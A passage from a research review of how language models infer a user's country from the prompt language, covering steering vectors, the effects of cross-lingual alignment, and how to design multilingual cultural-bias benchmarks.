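On average, a country's own vector closed 43% of the gap between giving only the language and stating the country, and the shared vector closed 27%. French was an exception, with little improvement from either vector. The researchers tried several layers and strengths and chose the best combination for each country, so these figures are best cases.

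The shared vector contains nothing about the target country, yet it moved answers toward the country associated with the prompt language. It may strengthen a connection between language and country that the model already has. In the five-option test, adding the vector raised the share of American answers to English prompts from 22% to 37%, so it does not only move answers away from the United States. The two-option test had left that possibility open, because subtracting the vector was the best way to get American answers there.

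Veselovsky and colleagues also built vectors from language alone, by subtracting activations for English questions from activations for the same questions in translation. These vectors raised local answers by about 8 points on average, compared with 16 for vectors built from prompts stating the user's country. The difference between Russian and English activations thus contains some information about Russia, but less than a sentence stating that the user lives there.

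### Stereotypes and neighbouring countries

Stating the country makes answers more local but also more alike and more stereotyped. Veselovsky and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B a set of 24 writing tasks, such as inventing a holiday or writing a recipe for a local dish, and collected 30 responses to each. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the responses averaged 0.33 with language only, 0.37 with the country stated and 0.34 with steering. Steering kept nearly all the variety of the language-only responses.

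GPT-4o then compared pairs of responses and picked the more stereotyped one, or the one more faithful to the culture. It could also declare a tie. The table gives the share of comparisons each kind of response won.

| Prompt language | More stereotyped: country stated | More stereotyped: steered | More faithful: country stated | More faithful: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 12.5% | 11.4% | 18.3% | 45.6% |
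| English | 40.3% | 15.6% | 14.7% | 16.4% |
| French | 19.2% | 26.7% | 16.9% | 30.6% |
| Russian | 15.8% | 8.9% | 20.6% | 25.0% |
| Turkish | 22.2% | 10.3% | 26.7% | 20.0% |

Steered responses were less stereotyped in four of the five languages and more faithful in four of the five. However, the published margins of error overlap in most cases, and the difference is clear only in English for stereotyping and only in Bengali for faithfulness. Only GPT-4o judged the responses, and Veselovsky and colleagues suggest asking people from each culture to judge them.

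Their sample responses also show that a vector can produce answers about the wrong country. With the vector for Turkey, a request for a traditional dance produced the dabke, which the model described as coming from Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. The vector for Bangladesh produced a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in India, and the one for Russia produced a recipe for Ukrainian borscht. These examples suggest that the vectors represent regions as much as countries.

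Work with more countries supports this. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 22 countries. Steering toward Japan also made responses more similar to what the model associates with South Korea and China. Steered responses won 48% of faithfulness comparisons against responses to prompts that stated the country, and lost 24%, with the rest tied. On the rarity of cultural details, they won 53% and lost 17%.

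Steering was less useful for some countries. Steered responses for Egypt won 5 comparisons and lost 11 when the prompt didn't state the country, but won 13 and lost 5 when it did. Khanuja and colleagues suggest that the vector for Egypt carries relevant detail but doesn't identify the country well enough by itself.

### How separate language and country are

Veselovsky and colleagues presented their paper at a conference in July 2026, but the seven models they studied all date from 2024. Later studies have looked in more detail at how models represent countries, though mostly in open models of a similar age, because outsiders can't inspect the activations of commercial models.

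Khanuja and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break activations into more interpretable features. In the early layers of Gemma 2 9B, the features that indicate a country mostly respond to words such as "Indian". In later layers, they respond to subjects such as Indian cuisine or Japanese government. Some features cover a whole region, including one for olives and olive oil that Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey share.

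The researchers also removed the country names from statements about each country's culture, then trained a simple classifier to identify the country from the model's activations. It scored 53% on a measure of accuracy where chance would give 4.5%, and more than 30% at every layer. Every layer therefore contains information about the country, including layers where changing that information has little effect on the answer.

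Studies of individual neurons, the smallest calculating units in a model, have found neurons linked to culture in different layers. Namazifard and Galke Poech (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, found neurons linked to particular cultures mostly in the upper layers and could change them largely independently of the neurons linked to languages. Yamamoto et al. (2026), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, found such neurons mainly in early to middle layers. Suppressing them lowered scores on cultural tests by up to 30% but hardly affected scores on general language tests. Differences in the models or in how the researchers selected neurons could explain why the locations differ.

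If language and country are largely separate inside the model, strengthening the language signal should do little to improve local knowledge. Two studies fit this prediction. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) used language vectors to improve results on mathematics and reasoning tasks across 19 languages. But when *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) applied language vectors to cultural questions, the largest gain for a single place was 1.5 points, and some settings made the answers worse.

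A poor result could also mean that the vector disturbed the model without adding useful information. To check for this, *Geometric Representations of African Languages* (2026) compares the vector's effect with that of random vectors added at the same layer and strength. Any study that claims a country-specific effect should include this check.

### The cost of making languages more alike

Users reasonably expect some questions, such as what percentage of the human body is water, to get the same answer in every language. Developers therefore use cross-lingual alignment, which makes a model's activations for a text and its translations more similar, so that facts learned in one language are available in the others. But alignment can also lead the model to give the same emergency number in every language, even though the correct number depends on the country.

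*Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) measured both effects in Gemma 3 12B, using Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. It used questions on academic and professional subjects to test universal facts, and BLEnD questions with the country removed to test whether the model would choose the local answer from the prompt language alone. The table gives the original model's accuracy and the change in percentage points under each of four alignment methods.

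| Method | What it does | Universal facts | Local answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.9% | 47.6% |
| English steering | Adds a vector that moves activations toward English | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| MIST | Fine-tunes the model on the same instructions in seven languages | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| CLO | Rewards answers in the language of the question over answers in another language | +1.9 | −3.4 |
| MidAlign | Trains the model to give translations similar activations at layer 24 | +2.3 | −2.7 |

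All four methods made answers about universal facts more accurate and local answers less accurate, by amounts that varied by language. With CLO, local accuracy fell by 7.2 points in Arabic but only 0.7 in Chinese. As training went on, the three methods that retrain the model also made it more likely to choose an answer associated with the United States or Britain.

Alignment itself may not have caused the whole loss. Han and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, ten times higher for CLO and MidAlign than for MIST. Larger changes could damage local knowledge even without bringing the languages closer together. All three methods also used instructions translated from English, which may have introduced American or British assumptions. Training on unrelated local text at the same learning rate would help separate these causes.

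Local accuracy also depends on which country's answers count as correct. BLEnD covers more than one Spanish-speaking country, but Han and colleagues counted only Spain's answers as correct in Spanish. A model that gives a Mexican answer is marked wrong even though it has used the language as a clue to the country. In Arabic they counted Algerian answers, because Algeria is the only Arabic-speaking country in BLEnD, so a model that assumes Egypt may also be marked wrong. The original model had its lowest local accuracy in these two languages, at 40% for Spanish and 39% for Arabic.

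To recover local answers, the researchers built a second vector from questions with and without the country, as Veselovsky and colleagues had done. This vector worked best at layer 28 of 48, while the English vector worked best at layer 20. The two vectors are nearly perpendicular at layer 28, so adding one barely moves an activation in the direction of the other. They are more closely aligned at layer 20, so adding both there could make them interfere.

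Their method, Surgical Steering, therefore adds the English vector at layer 20 and the local vector at layer 28. It raised local accuracy from 47.6% to 55.4% in the original model, from 46.9% to 54.4% after MIST, and from 44.3% to 50.9% after CLO. Accuracy on universal facts also rose in all three cases, by no more than 0.6 points.

Nearly all of the local improvement came from the vector at layer 28, which by itself raised the original model to 55.3%. The same kind of vector at layer 20 raised it only to 48.7%. Korean gained the most from the layer 28 vector (13 points) and Arabic the least (2 points).

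These results suggest that alignment is not the main reason for weak localization. The original model gained 7.8 points from steering, more than twice the largest loss from any alignment method. Even before alignment, it often failed to use local facts it had learned.

Han and colleagues conclude that alignment permanently removes some local knowledge, because even after steering, the aligned models never do as well as the original. The CLO model, for example, was still 4.5 points behind. But a fact that one vector fails to recover may still be in the model. Stating the country in the question would test this more directly. If the CLO model then does as well as the original, it still has the knowledge but doesn't use it when language is the only clue to the country.

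### Why language is a weak clue here but a strong one in CROQ

When prompted in Russian with five options, Gemma 2 9B chose the Russian answer only 29% of the time, far below CROQ's average own-country share. This is most likely because identifying a country and using it are separate steps, and CROQ mainly tests the first.

In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) tested separately whether models infer a user's country and whether they apply it in their answers. They gave newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL, English conversations with clues to the user's country, such as a French shop or a phone number in the French format. The models then had to read a temperature, distance or price from a picture and answer in the user's local units.

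With one clue, models identified the right country about 80% of the time, and with two they almost always did. Their choice of units improved much more slowly, even though the prompt included an instruction to suit the answer to the user's cultural background. When Miao and colleagues instructed the models to work out the user's background before answering, the larger models nearly closed the gap between identifying the country and choosing the right units.

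The case study also included some translated conversations. Their language made the country very easy to identify, but the models still didn't always use the right units. Though small, this study comes closest to explaining the pumpkin example. The model can connect Japanese with Japan and can give the colour of Japanese pumpkins, but it doesn't necessarily combine the two when it answers the question directly.

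CROQ's instruction, "Choose yourself the place", has much the same effect as telling a model to work out the country first. Once the model has written "In Japan", it continues much as if the user had stated the country. The pumpkin question asked for a one-word answer, which left no room to work out a country first.

The format of the questions also matters. The five-option test used by Veselovsky and colleagues always included an American answer, such as "George" or "Chicago". In CROQ, the model has to name a country itself, and after a prompt in Bengali, text about Bangladesh or India is a likely continuation. CROQ also counts any country associated with the prompt's language, while the five-option test accepts only one country per language.

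The two tests agree somewhat better on how languages compare. Four languages appear in both.

| Prompt language | Local answers, five options | Own-country share in CROQ |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 42% | 78% |
| Russian | 29% | 36% |
| French | 23% | 56% |
| English | 22% | 31% |

Bengali is highest and English lowest in both columns, though French and Russian swap places. This order is compatible with language having a similar effect in both tests, but four languages and one small model are too few to establish a pattern.

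A model's default country can also depend on how it is measured. Khanuja and colleagues found that 60% of Gemma 2 9B's responses to prompts without a country were closest to the United States or the United Kingdom. Their method assigns every response to the nearest of 22 countries, even if the response mentions no country, as in an explanation of gravity. A generic English text may resemble American or British text without being about either country, so this figure doesn't contradict the many references to Japan in CROQ's English answers.

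Researchers could test this explanation by adding "First name the country this question is about" to the questions used by Veselovsky and colleagues. If the main problem is that models fail to use the country, most of the explicit-implicit localization gap should disappear in languages such as Turkish and Japanese. Much of it should remain in Spanish or Arabic, because people speak these languages in many countries and a model can name the wrong one.

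## How to test for cultural bias when language carries a country

A test that names the country in every question measures a model's knowledge of that country, but not which country the model defaults to when the prompt names none. Many cultural tests use only such questions, and many use only English, so they can miss both wrong defaults and effects that appear in other languages.

### Knowledge and defaults

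CulturalBench, a test covering 45 regions, names the country in every question. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) points out that the test has no version without the country, so its scores don't show what a model defaults to when no country is named. In the same paper's comparison, naming the country improved the results of Llama 3 8B but lowered those of GPT-5.

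Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They asked four models how acceptable people in 90 societies would find 15 behaviours, such as kissing or eating, in each of ten situations, and compared the ratings with a survey of 25,422 people. They also asked for ratings without naming a society.

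When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own ratings for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings were slightly closer to its ratings for Australia. The same ratings were not especially close to Americans' actual survey answers, which ranked only between 4th and 24th out of 90 in closeness. Comparing the models only with the survey would therefore have missed this default. To find out which country a model assumes, researchers need to compare its answers with the answers it gives about named countries, even if those are wrong.

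A model's default country isn't always the United States. *CulTrace* (2025) found that a Llama model wrongly defaulted to Japan and a small Gemma model to the United States. In *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026), text about time that named no culture was closer to the American version than to the Indian or Brazilian one, but text about success was closer to the Japanese version than to the American one.

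A test of which places a model favors by default doesn't need questions with a single correct answer. *DiSCo* (2026) has 304 questions that name no country, each with four equally valid options from different places, so researchers can count which places a model chooses. But the 12 places in the test don't include Japan, so it couldn't have detected the preference for Japan that CROQ found.

### Why English alone is not enough

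Some effects hardly appear in English. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 22 jobs and household tasks in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*. They asked the models directly whether men or women usually do each one in a given country, then asked for scripts and other media about, for example, "an Indian person" working as a doctor. The table shows both kinds of answer as a male share, counting characters of unclear gender as half male.

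| Country | Prompt language | Male share, direct question | Male share, generated media |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | English | 47% | 51% |
| India | Hindi | 51% | 84% |
| Nigeria | English | 43% | 51% |
| Nigeria | Yoruba | 39% | 72% |
| Nigeria | Hausa | 41% | 50% |
| Kenya | English | 45% | 51% |
| Kenya | Swahili | 47% | 62% |

An English test would suggest that Indian characters are about as likely to be women as men, but in Hindi most were men. Hausa showed no such effect, so testing in one local language can't replace testing in another, even within Nigeria.

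These prompts all state the nationality, so the results are about gender rather than default countries. They still show that naming a country doesn't remove the influence of the prompt language. Wording may explain part of the Hindi result, because the Hindi prompts use grammatically masculine forms for "a person". It can't explain the Yoruba result in the same way, because Yoruba has no grammatical gender.

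The English figure for generated media is 51.3% for every country, including the United States. Either the nationality made almost no difference in English, or the published figures pool the English scripts across nationalities. Separate counts for each nationality would show which explanation is correct.

### Separating command of a language from local knowledge

A low score in Telugu could mean that a model knows little about life in Telugu-speaking India, or just that it handles Telugu badly. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) separate these explanations with a difference-in-differences design, which uses the change in one set of questions to correct the change in another. They tested 79 models in 13 languages, each paired with one place.

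One set of questions requires local knowledge, such as regional history or law. The other is culture-neutral and covers general academic subjects. The models answered both sets in English and in the local language. Because the two sets differ in difficulty, Zhang and colleagues estimate ability with a standard model from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's ability on one set of questions in one language, and *b* is the difficulty of the question, which they assume is the same in every language. They then calculate three gaps:

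local gap = θ(local questions, local language) − θ(local questions, English)

global gap = θ(neutral questions, local language) − θ(neutral questions, English)

knowledge gap = local gap − global gap.

For Telugu and Nepali, the languages with the least text in the study, the average local gap was −0.27 and the average global gap was −1.22. The knowledge gap is therefore −0.27 − (−1.22) = +0.95.

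Suppose a model answers half of both the neutral and the local questions correctly in English. With a global gap of −1.22, switching to the local language lowers its accuracy on neutral questions to 1 / (1 + e^1.22), or 23%. With a local gap of −0.27, its accuracy on local questions falls only to 43%. If poor command of the language were the only influence, both would fall to 23%. So the local language seems to make local knowledge easier to retrieve, though the model still does better in English even on these questions.

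Zhang and colleagues found a positive knowledge gap in 98% of the model-language pairs they examined. Before the correction, the advantage of the local language was clearest in Chinese (+0.48) and French (+0.42). Even without the correction, four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered local questions better in the local language in most cases.

Translation may exaggerate this result. The neutral questions were translated from English into the local languages, while the local questions were translated from the local languages into English. Suppose translation lowers ability by *t* in either direction. This lowers the global gap by *t* and raises the local gap by *t*, which adds 2*t* to the knowledge gap. If *t* were 0.2, translation would account for 0.4 of the 0.95.

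Native speakers checked the English versions of the local questions, and the researchers dropped poor translations. But if a model was trained on the original exam question, even a perfect translation can be harder for it than the original. Writing half of each set in English and half in the local language would largely remove this problem.

Every local question begins by naming the country, as in "In Greece". The study therefore measures how well models retrieve knowledge in each language, and can't show whether a model would assume Greece without that phrase. Still, culture-neutral questions would be useful in any multilingual test of cultural bias.

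### Averages that hide opposite effects

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice cultural mistakes that users don't ask about. For example, a user in Türkiye might mention throwing away bread, which many people there consider disrespectful, while asking for help with something else. Ten leading models recognized such mistakes in 83% of short, direct questions, but in 50% of longer requests where the mistake was a minor detail. For Grok 4.20, recognition fell from 84% to 25%. The two kinds of prompt also differ in length and framing, but the drop shows how much direct questions can overstate a model's ability to notice cultural mistakes in ordinary tasks.

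In a comparison of seven countries, the models recognized more of the mistakes when prompted in the local language for Spain, France and Germany, by 0.9 to 6.3 points. They did better in English for Türkiye, South Korea, India and Japan, by 1.3 to 4.2 points. These differences largely cancelled out in the overall results, which were 47.48% in the local language and 47.54% in English.

If the direction of the effect were unrelated to region, three countries and four would separate this neatly only once in 35 times. Choi and colleagues call the pattern only suggestive because the countries are few and the effects small. One explanation they propose is that much of the commentary about non-European customs is in English. Another possibility is that the models detect fewer details of any kind in Hindi or Turkish. Requests that contain an ordinary mistake, such as two appointments at the same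 time, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Larger differences that are not more accurate

Models make societies look too similar. Eriksson and colleagues found that differences between societies were less than half as large in the models' ratings as in the survey. Prompting in local languages made the differences larger but not always more accurate.

To check this, Eriksson and colleagues asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in English and in each country's own language. In the table, spread is the variation between countries in the model's ratings as a fraction of that in the survey. The slope measures how much of the real differences between countries the model reproduces. With a slope of 0.4, a country 0.5 points below the survey mean would on average be rated 0.2 points below the model's mean.

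| Model | Spread, English | Spread, own languages | Slope, English | Slope, own languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

The spread for Claude Opus 4.6 nearly doubled, but the slope hardly changed. None of the four changes in slope is clearly larger than chance would produce. In a broader comparison of 16 societies, using local languages improved the average correlation with the survey by only 0.04 to 0.12.

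The language of a prompt can create differences between countries' ratings that don't reflect any knowledge of those countries. If a model gave lower ratings whenever it answered in Turkish, Turkey would look different from Germany when each was rated in its own language. Asking about all four countries in Turkish, as Eriksson and colleagues also did, helps to detect this.

Another useful check is to compare countries that share a language. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire and rated some behaviours differently. None of the models reproduced these differences in either English or Arabic, even though the prompts named the country.

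### Whether language conveys the country

In *CULEMO*, Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model can infer a country from the prompt language when it predicts emotions. People in six countries labelled how they would feel in 400 situations, such as not tipping a waiter. Models then chose among joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt and neutral. Some prompts began by stating the country, as in "You live in Germany", and others didn't.

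Belay and colleagues conclude that language alone doesn't reliably convey the country, but their published tables support a weaker conclusion. The next table averages the results of ten models for the five countries other than the United States.

| Prompt language | Country not named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| English | 49% | 48% |
| Local language | 40% | 41% |

English prompts that name the country score 8 points higher than local-language prompts that don't. Nearly all of this difference comes from models doing worse in the local languages, rather than from an explicit-implicit localization gap, because naming the country changes accuracy by only about one point within each language. Belay and colleagues also report that GPT-4 gained 21 points in Hindi when the prompt named India, but their tables show 40% with the country and 41% without it.

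Naming the country didn't help in English prompts either, even though those prompts otherwise contain little to suggest India or Ethiopia. The models, which date from 2024 or earlier, seem to have been capable of few country-specific answers. If so, this test can't show how well a prompt's language indicates a country.

The answer key can also make scores misleading when one answer dominates. Germans labelled 87% of the situations neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would beat the best model in German, which scored 72%. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect in survey questions. On one question, 52% of Chinese respondents chose the lowest option, so a model that gives mostly low answers can appear to match China even if it contains little information about the country. Reporting the score from always giving the most common answer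 alongside each model's score would reveal such cases.

### What an unbiased answer would be

Researchers disagree about what a model should do when it can't tell which country the user means. Suppose 70% of a language's users live in country A, 20% in B and 10% in C, and each wants an answer about their own country. The table shows how many users would get that answer under three rules.

| How the model chooses | All users | Users in A | Users in B | Users in C | Average of the countries |
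|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 70% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| In proportion to users | 54% | 70% | 20% | 10% | 33% |
| Equal chance for each country | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The last column is the same for every rule. Users in a country get the right answer as often as the model names that country, and these probabilities always add up to 1, so the average across three countries is always one third. Without more information, a different rule can only help users in one country by hurting users in another.

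**Equal weight per country** is the standard used in LocQA's regional score. It counts any uneven split between countries as a bias, so in German, Liechtenstein would count as much as Germany. This keeps small countries visible, which matters for stories, examples and travel ideas. But it gives most users the wrong country's facts, and the result depends on which countries are on the list.

Under **speaker weighting**, a model is biased if a country's share of the answers differs from its share of speakers. This standard reflects who is likely to be asking. The models in LocQA favoured large countries less than it requires, which, as Mor-Lan and colleagues note, keeps small ones visible. In the table, however, proportional answers serve fewer users than always choosing the largest country, and still fail 90% of the users in C. The number of speakers is also only a rough guide to the number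 of chatbot users.

Judging answers by **the user's actual country** comes closest to what users need for questions about taxes, emergency numbers and voting. Bias then means that some groups, such as Spanish speakers in Arizona, get wrong answers more often than others. But the model needs the user's location, which some people won't want to share. Location can also mislead, since a Kenyan student in Berlin who asks in Swahili about wedding customs probably doesn't mean German ones. Researchers who use this standard have to specify who is asking and why.

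A model can avoid guessing by asking which country the user means. The extra message is often worthwhile for legal questions, but it is a nuisance when someone just wants a short story about a family dinner. Asking can also be biased. A model might ask Spanish speakers where they live but answer English speakers as if they were American, which would save Americans time but mislead everyone else who writes in English. A test should therefore compare how often a model asks in each language.

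Even when a model picks the right country, people can disagree about how it should portray that country. Kazemi and colleagues ask whether generated media should match what people in a country currently report in surveys about gender roles or show a more balanced picture. When they told GPT-5.1 to include balanced representation, the correlation between its output and the local surveys fell from 0.45 to −0.22. A model can't fully meet both goals where the surveys show an imbalance, and no test can determine which goal is better.

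The sensible standard depends on the request. Rules and emergency information should fit the user's country, and the model should ask which country that is if it can't tell. For stories and examples, variety matters more. Researchers should choose a standard for each type of question before they see the results, and publish the counts so that others can apply a different standard.

### A concrete design

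A better test could use English, Spanish, Japanese, Hindi and Swahili, and name six countries: the United States, Mexico, Spain, Japan, India and Kenya. It would have 200 questions whose answers differ between these countries and 100 whose answers are the same everywhere. Native speakers would write a fifth of the questions in each language, so that the questions aren't always translated from English.

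Each of the 200 questions would appear in every language with each country named, including mismatched pairs such as Japan in Swahili. It would also appear without a country in two formats. In the free format, the model gets only the question. In the forced format, it must choose one country, name it and answer for it. With three repetitions, this requires:

- 200 × 5 × 6 × 3 = 18,000 prompts that name a country
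- 200 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 6,000 prompts that leave the country open
- 100 × 5 × 3 = 1,500 prompts with universal questions

The total is 25,500 prompts per model, fewer than the 31,680 in CROQ. The universal questions would show how well the model handles each language, as the neutral questions do in *The Masked Advantage*.

The other languages provide the baseline. Suppose a model gives the answer for Japan at these invented rates:

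| Prompt language | Japan named | Country not named |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 80% | 60% |
| Average of the other four | 75% | 15% |

Prompting in Japanese raises the share of Japanese answers by 45 points when the prompt names no country. It raises the share by only 5 points when the prompt names Japan, which reflects better retrieval or a better command of the language. The difference, 45 − 5 = 40 points, estimates how much prompting in Japanese changes the country the model assumes. Among the Japanese prompts, the share is 20 points lower when the country isn't named, and those 20 points are the answers the model gets wrong only because the prompt doesn't name the country.

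A test should report free and forced answers separately. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) ranked countries by how well models matched each country's survey answers, and found that the ranking changed with the method used to obtain the models' answers. A single combined score would hide such changes. Some of the free prompts should be ordinary tasks, such as drafting a note to employees about public holidays, because models often miss details in tasks even when they recognize those details in direct questions.

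For every language, researchers should report how many responses name one country, list several, ask which country the user means, give only general information, refuse, or make no sense. They should count these separately because a clarifying question is useful and a garbled answer isn't, though neither names a country. They should also report how often responses name a country associated with the prompt's language, as a share calculated both with and without the responses that name no country.

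Two native speakers should check at least 300 of the judge model's labels in each language, including 100 where the judge found no country. If they find no errors in 300 randomly chosen labels, the true error rate is probably below 1%. For Spanish, one checker should come from Mexico and the other from Spain, since each may miss references to the other's country.

The translated questions need checking as well. Native speakers translated the prompts for Kazemi and colleagues, but still confused "cook" with "police officer" in the Yoruba version. A second speaker would probably catch a mistake like this by translating each question back into the original language without seeing the original text.
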